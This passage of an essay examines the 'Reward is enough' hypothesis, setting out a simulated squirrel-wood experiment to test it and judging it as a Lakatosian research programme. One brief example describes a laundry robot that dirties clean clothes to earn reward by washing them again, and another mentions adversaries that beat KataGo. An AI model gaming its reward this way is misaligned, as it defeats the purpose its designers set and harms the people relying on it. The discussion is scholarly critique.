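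"Reward is enough" lists seven abilities in its abstract: knowledge, learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation. Evidence about a single ability, such as memory in birds that store food, is much weaker evidence for the whole list. Even if 90% of the pairs demand each ability, the exceptions could be a different 10% for each, leaving only 30% of pairs that demand all seven.

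A testable formulation also needs limits on what counts as a reward. Hanson described experiments from the 1970s in which rats could press a lever for food or eat freely from a bowl. They pressed the lever and ignored the bowl. When the lever was locked, they ate some of the free food but soon went back to check the lever. Sutton answered that "we don't know what our rewards are" and that they probably include intrinsic motivation, such as valuing an understanding of the world for its own sake.

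He may be right about the rats, but his answer weakens the demand claim. If an animal's reward includes understanding the world, it is unsurprising that maximising this reward requires knowledge. The claim is informative only for rewards such as food, warmth or pebbles, which aren't defined in terms of the abilities.

Researchers can't examine every policy, but they can look for counterexamples. They could erase an agent's memory at the end of every autumn, train it on the usual reward, and see whether it still reaches a specified return. If it does, reaching that return in that environment doesn't require the erased memory. If a long search finds no such agent, the claim that the memory is required has survived a test, though such an agent might still exist.

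### What unlimited experience makes possible

The unlimited learning claim follows from the demand claim under some conditions. Suppose an agent can restart after each episode and every return lies between 0 and 1. The agent tries every policy it has the capacity to carry out, repeats each one often enough to estimate its average return, and keeps the best.

An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 2²⁰⁰ policies that choose one action per state. Running each one for about 29,000 episodes, or about 5 × 10⁶⁴ episodes in total, is enough to find a policy within 0.1 of the best with 99% probability. If every policy within 0.1 of the best has the listed abilities, so does the one this search finds. Because the search simply tries every policy, we can infer little about practical learning from the claim.

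Without fresh starts, the claim can be false. Suppose a squirrel must eat either red or blue berries to survive. Red berries are deadly in one wood and blue berries in another, and nothing else distinguishes the woods. A squirrel that always tries the same color first dies in one of the woods, and a squirrel that chooses at random dies half the time in each. No single algorithm reliably survives in both woods, and the promise of unlimited experience doesn't help because the squirrel can't learn after it dies.

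Silver and colleagues recognise a similar limit. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn that lions are dangerous, so it needs innate knowledge. A defender of the unlimited learning claim must therefore either leave such environments off the list or allow some innate knowledge. Without a limit on that knowledge, the claim would be trivial, because the algorithm could start with the right policy.

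Some researchers make a different claim, that learning from reward is necessary. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes to Hutter, Jeff Clune, Sutton and others the belief that reinforcement learning is a necessary part of any general problem solver, and says that the reward-is-enough hypothesis summarises this belief. But being necessary is different from being enough. A system that became generally intelligent purely by predicting text would show that learning from reward isn't necessary, and leave open whether it is enough.

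"Reward is enough" contains a cautious version of both claims. Besides its main hypothesis, it suggests that reinforcement learning agents "may be the only feasible solutions" in environments as complex as the natural world.

### A full test of the budgeted learning claim

One possible test uses a simulated wood. The numbers below are illustrative, but researchers would have to fix all of them before training began.

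The wood is 500 metres across and has seasons, weather and hawks. Its 20 squirrels all learn by the same algorithm. Nuts fall in autumn and snow covers the ground in winter. A year lasts 100,000 steps, and no squirrel lives longer than five years. Squirrels can make 16 different sounds. A program creates a new wood for each generation. One team writes this program, and a second team that hasn't seen it supplies the algorithm.

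A squirrel receives a reward of 1 at each step when it isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and its return is the undiscounted sum of these rewards over its life. With a discount factor γ of 0.999 per step, a reward 30,000 steps away would count about 10⁻¹³ as much as an immediate one, so burying nuts for the winter would add almost nothing to the return.

The second team may use:

- a general-purpose network with memory and random starting weights;
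- a general planning method;
- training to predict the squirrel's own observations;
- a curiosity bonus, if its definition mentions nothing specific to the wood.

The team isn't allowed to use human text or demonstrations, pre-trained networks, rewards for intermediate steps, or tasks arranged in a helpful order. The network's weights carry over between generations, but a squirrel's memories of its own life don't.

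Each training run is limited to 10 billion steps of experience, summed over all the squirrels, and 10²¹ computer operations. The experience limit is 100 times what DreamerV3 needed to find diamonds reliably in Minecraft, and somewhat less than what the agents in the XLand comparison had. The team does ten separate runs.

Before the test, engineers build a reference squirrel by any means, including human help. They then disable its abilities one at a time. If losing an ability reduces the squirrel's return by less than a quarter, they change the wood and check again. This avoids testing for abilities that are plainly useless there, though it doesn't prove that the wood requires each ability.

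After training, the researchers measure five abilities without referring to reward.

| Ability | Situation | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Snow covers the squirrel's buried nuts | It finds a nut at least three times as often per dig as a copy with its memories of autumn erased |
| Generalisation | The squirrel meets nuts of unfamiliar shapes | It opens at least 80% as many as it does of the familiar kinds |
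| Planning | A flood blocks its usual route to a store | It takes the shortest open route at the first attempt in at least 70% of trials |
| Social intelligence | A rival either watches it bury nuts or sits behind a screen | It moves the nuts afterwards at least twice as often if the rival was watching |
| Communication | One squirrel has seen food, and another can only hear the first | The listener finds the food at least twice as often as when researchers scramble the sounds |

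The budgeted learning claim fails for this algorithm if any ability misses its pass mark in five or more of the ten runs. This rule makes some allowance for luck. An algorithm that acquired each ability in 90% of runs would have less than a 1% chance of failing the whole test. An algorithm that passed one of the measurements by accident in 5% of runs would have about a three-in-a-million chance of passing it in the six or more runs the rule requires.

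If the squirrels lacked memory, their returns would help explain why. If they earned much less than the reference squirrel, the algorithm probably didn't learn all it could have from the wood. If they earned as much, memory wasn't necessary for that return in the wood, so the demand claim would be wrong.

A defender could legitimately respond to a failure by proposing another algorithm. The new algorithm would need its own test, and the original failure would still count as evidence.

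A pass would support the claim only for these five abilities in this kind of wood. People chose the snow, the hawks and the rivals, and calls about food are much simpler than human language. Testing for general intelligence would take a much longer list of abilities, and the wood might not require them.

### Judging reward as a research programme

No single experiment can settle the research claim, because it concerns how productive an approach will be over many years. In his BBC radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) objected to Popper's criterion of falsifiability because scientists often keep good theories despite facts that contradict them. He therefore proposed judging whole research programmes instead of single hypotheses.

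A research programme has a hard core of claims that its followers refuse to give up, a "protective belt" of assumptions that they can change, and methods for solving problems. The core of Isaac Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. If a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers could question their assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, or calculate where an unseen planet would have to be.

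Lakatos argued that this is acceptable as long as the programme keeps predicting new facts. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict a comet's return 72 years ahead, and it came back as he had said. In a degenerating programme, researchers only adjust their assumptions to fit known facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* adds that novelty is partly comparative, so a prediction doesn't count as new if rival programmes or conventional wisdom already make it.

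The core of the reward programme is the claim that intelligence serves to maximise reward. Its protective belt includes assumptions about which environments are rich, what an animal's reward is, and how much knowledge is innate. When an agent lacks an ability, the programme's method is to improve the environment or the learner instead of giving the ability its own objective.

Some work since 2021 supports the programme. The learning rule discovered through reward was better when it came from Atari games than from simple grid worlds, but many researchers outside the programme would also expect varied training to help. The rule also outperformed rules designed by people, which is stronger evidence because researchers who relied on human design would have had less reason to expect it. AdA's ability to experiment with unfamiliar objects supports the programme too, though its designers' choices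 contributed to that ability.

The weakness in the Go program KataGo is a good test of how the "reward is enough" research programme handles failure. A defender can say that KataGo never needed the missing skill when it played against copies of itself. This is more than an empty excuse because it predicts that training against such attacks should produce the skill. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested several defences, including training of this kind. The prediction was partly right, since some defences protected against known attacks, but the tests also showed that newly trained adversaries could still beat every defended program.

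DeepSeek-R1-Zero's habit of checking its work isn't evidence for one programme over the other, because people who attribute such behaviour to training on human text could expect it too. The broader success of language models is even harder to credit to the reward programme. Silver and colleagues noted in 2021 that predicting text had already advanced work on grammar, parsing, summarisation and dialogue, which researchers had often studied separately. Companies did later train language models on reward, which fits their doubt that prediction alone would be enough. But the models got much of their breadth from predicting text, and no agent has yet learned anything like human language from reward without human data.

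The record since 2021 therefore supports having one objective instead of many, but it doesn't show that the objective should be reward. The research claim is defensible if it compares reward only with separate objectives for each ability. It is harder to defend if it means that reward is the best single objective, because prediction is a strong competitor and the most capable systems use both.

Other proposed objectives also have problems. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that organisms act to minimise surprise. Chen discusses the objection that such an organism should go into a dark room and stay there, because nothing surprising would happen. Reward can also lead to absurd behaviour, as in Chen's example of a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes so it can wash them again. Zhou and colleagues propose that agents maximise control over their own knowledge,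 but they illustrate the idea with examples and don't test it against an agent trained on reward.

Even sympathetic researchers weaken the research claim by adding conditions. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* supports maximising value as a single principle, but only with an appropriately designed value function. Silver and his co-authors expected intelligence to arise from almost any simple reward. If intelligence needs a carefully designed reward, much of the work researchers had put into separate objectives will go into designing that reward instead.

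Lakatos advised patience with young programmes, which may take decades to produce results, and he did not think it dishonest to keep trying to revive a degenerating one. But he insisted on keeping the record public. For the reward programme, that record would include the prediction that a single reward in a single complex environment can produce general intelligence, which nobody has yet confirmed. It would also include Silver and Sutton's 2025 prediction, still too recent to judge, that agents will come to improve far more from their own experience than from human data.

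### Reading the hypothesis as a perspective

A defender might answer both objections by saying that the critics have mistaken a way of describing intelligence for a theory. On this reading, "can be understood as" introduces a description that predicts nothing. It should be judged by its usefulness rather than its truth, like the choice to give a harbour's position in latitude and longitude.

Chen judges such a proposal by standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good definition should stay close to the ordinary meaning of the word, be exact, lead to further discoveries and be simple. Defining intelligence as maximising reward is simple, but Chen finds problems with how closely it matches the word's ordinary meaning.

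Sutton's remarks to Hanson partly support this reading. He invoked the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes and why from the methods it uses and from its physical parts. Reinforcement learning, Sutton said, is about "what you're computing and why, but not how." This explains why he didn't expect "Reward is enough" to describe how an agent builds a model of the world, though he thought pursuing reward would drive the agent to build one.

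But a claim about what a system computes can still be wrong. If someone says a machine adds two numbers, but it gives 6 for 2 and 3, they are wrong, however the machine works inside. Likewise, a squirrel's brain might not maximise food or any other single quantity. Under Marr's distinction, Sutton doesn't have to explain how the brain works, but he still needs evidence about what it maximises.

Sutton seems to accept that such claims could be wrong. In the AIhub interview, he called the idea that reward is a single number his "null hypothesis" and said he would keep it as long as he could. A null hypothesis is an assumption that people keep until the evidence against it is strong enough. He didn't say what evidence would make him give it up.

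Treating the whole hypothesis as a perspective would greatly weaken it. AlphaZero's success could illustrate the perspective but no longer confirm it. Defenders couldn't say that other perspectives are mistaken, since the same behaviour might also be described as minimising surprise. They would also have to drop the conjecture that powerful agents will become intelligent in practice, which Silver and colleagues describe as a possible "complete pathway" to artificial general intelligence.

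They would also lose their explanation of why abilities exist. Saying that an animal can tell crocodiles from logs because crocodiles might eat it implies that the ability would be less useful in a river without crocodiles, which biologists could test. A perspective that implied nothing about such a river would not explain the animal's ability.
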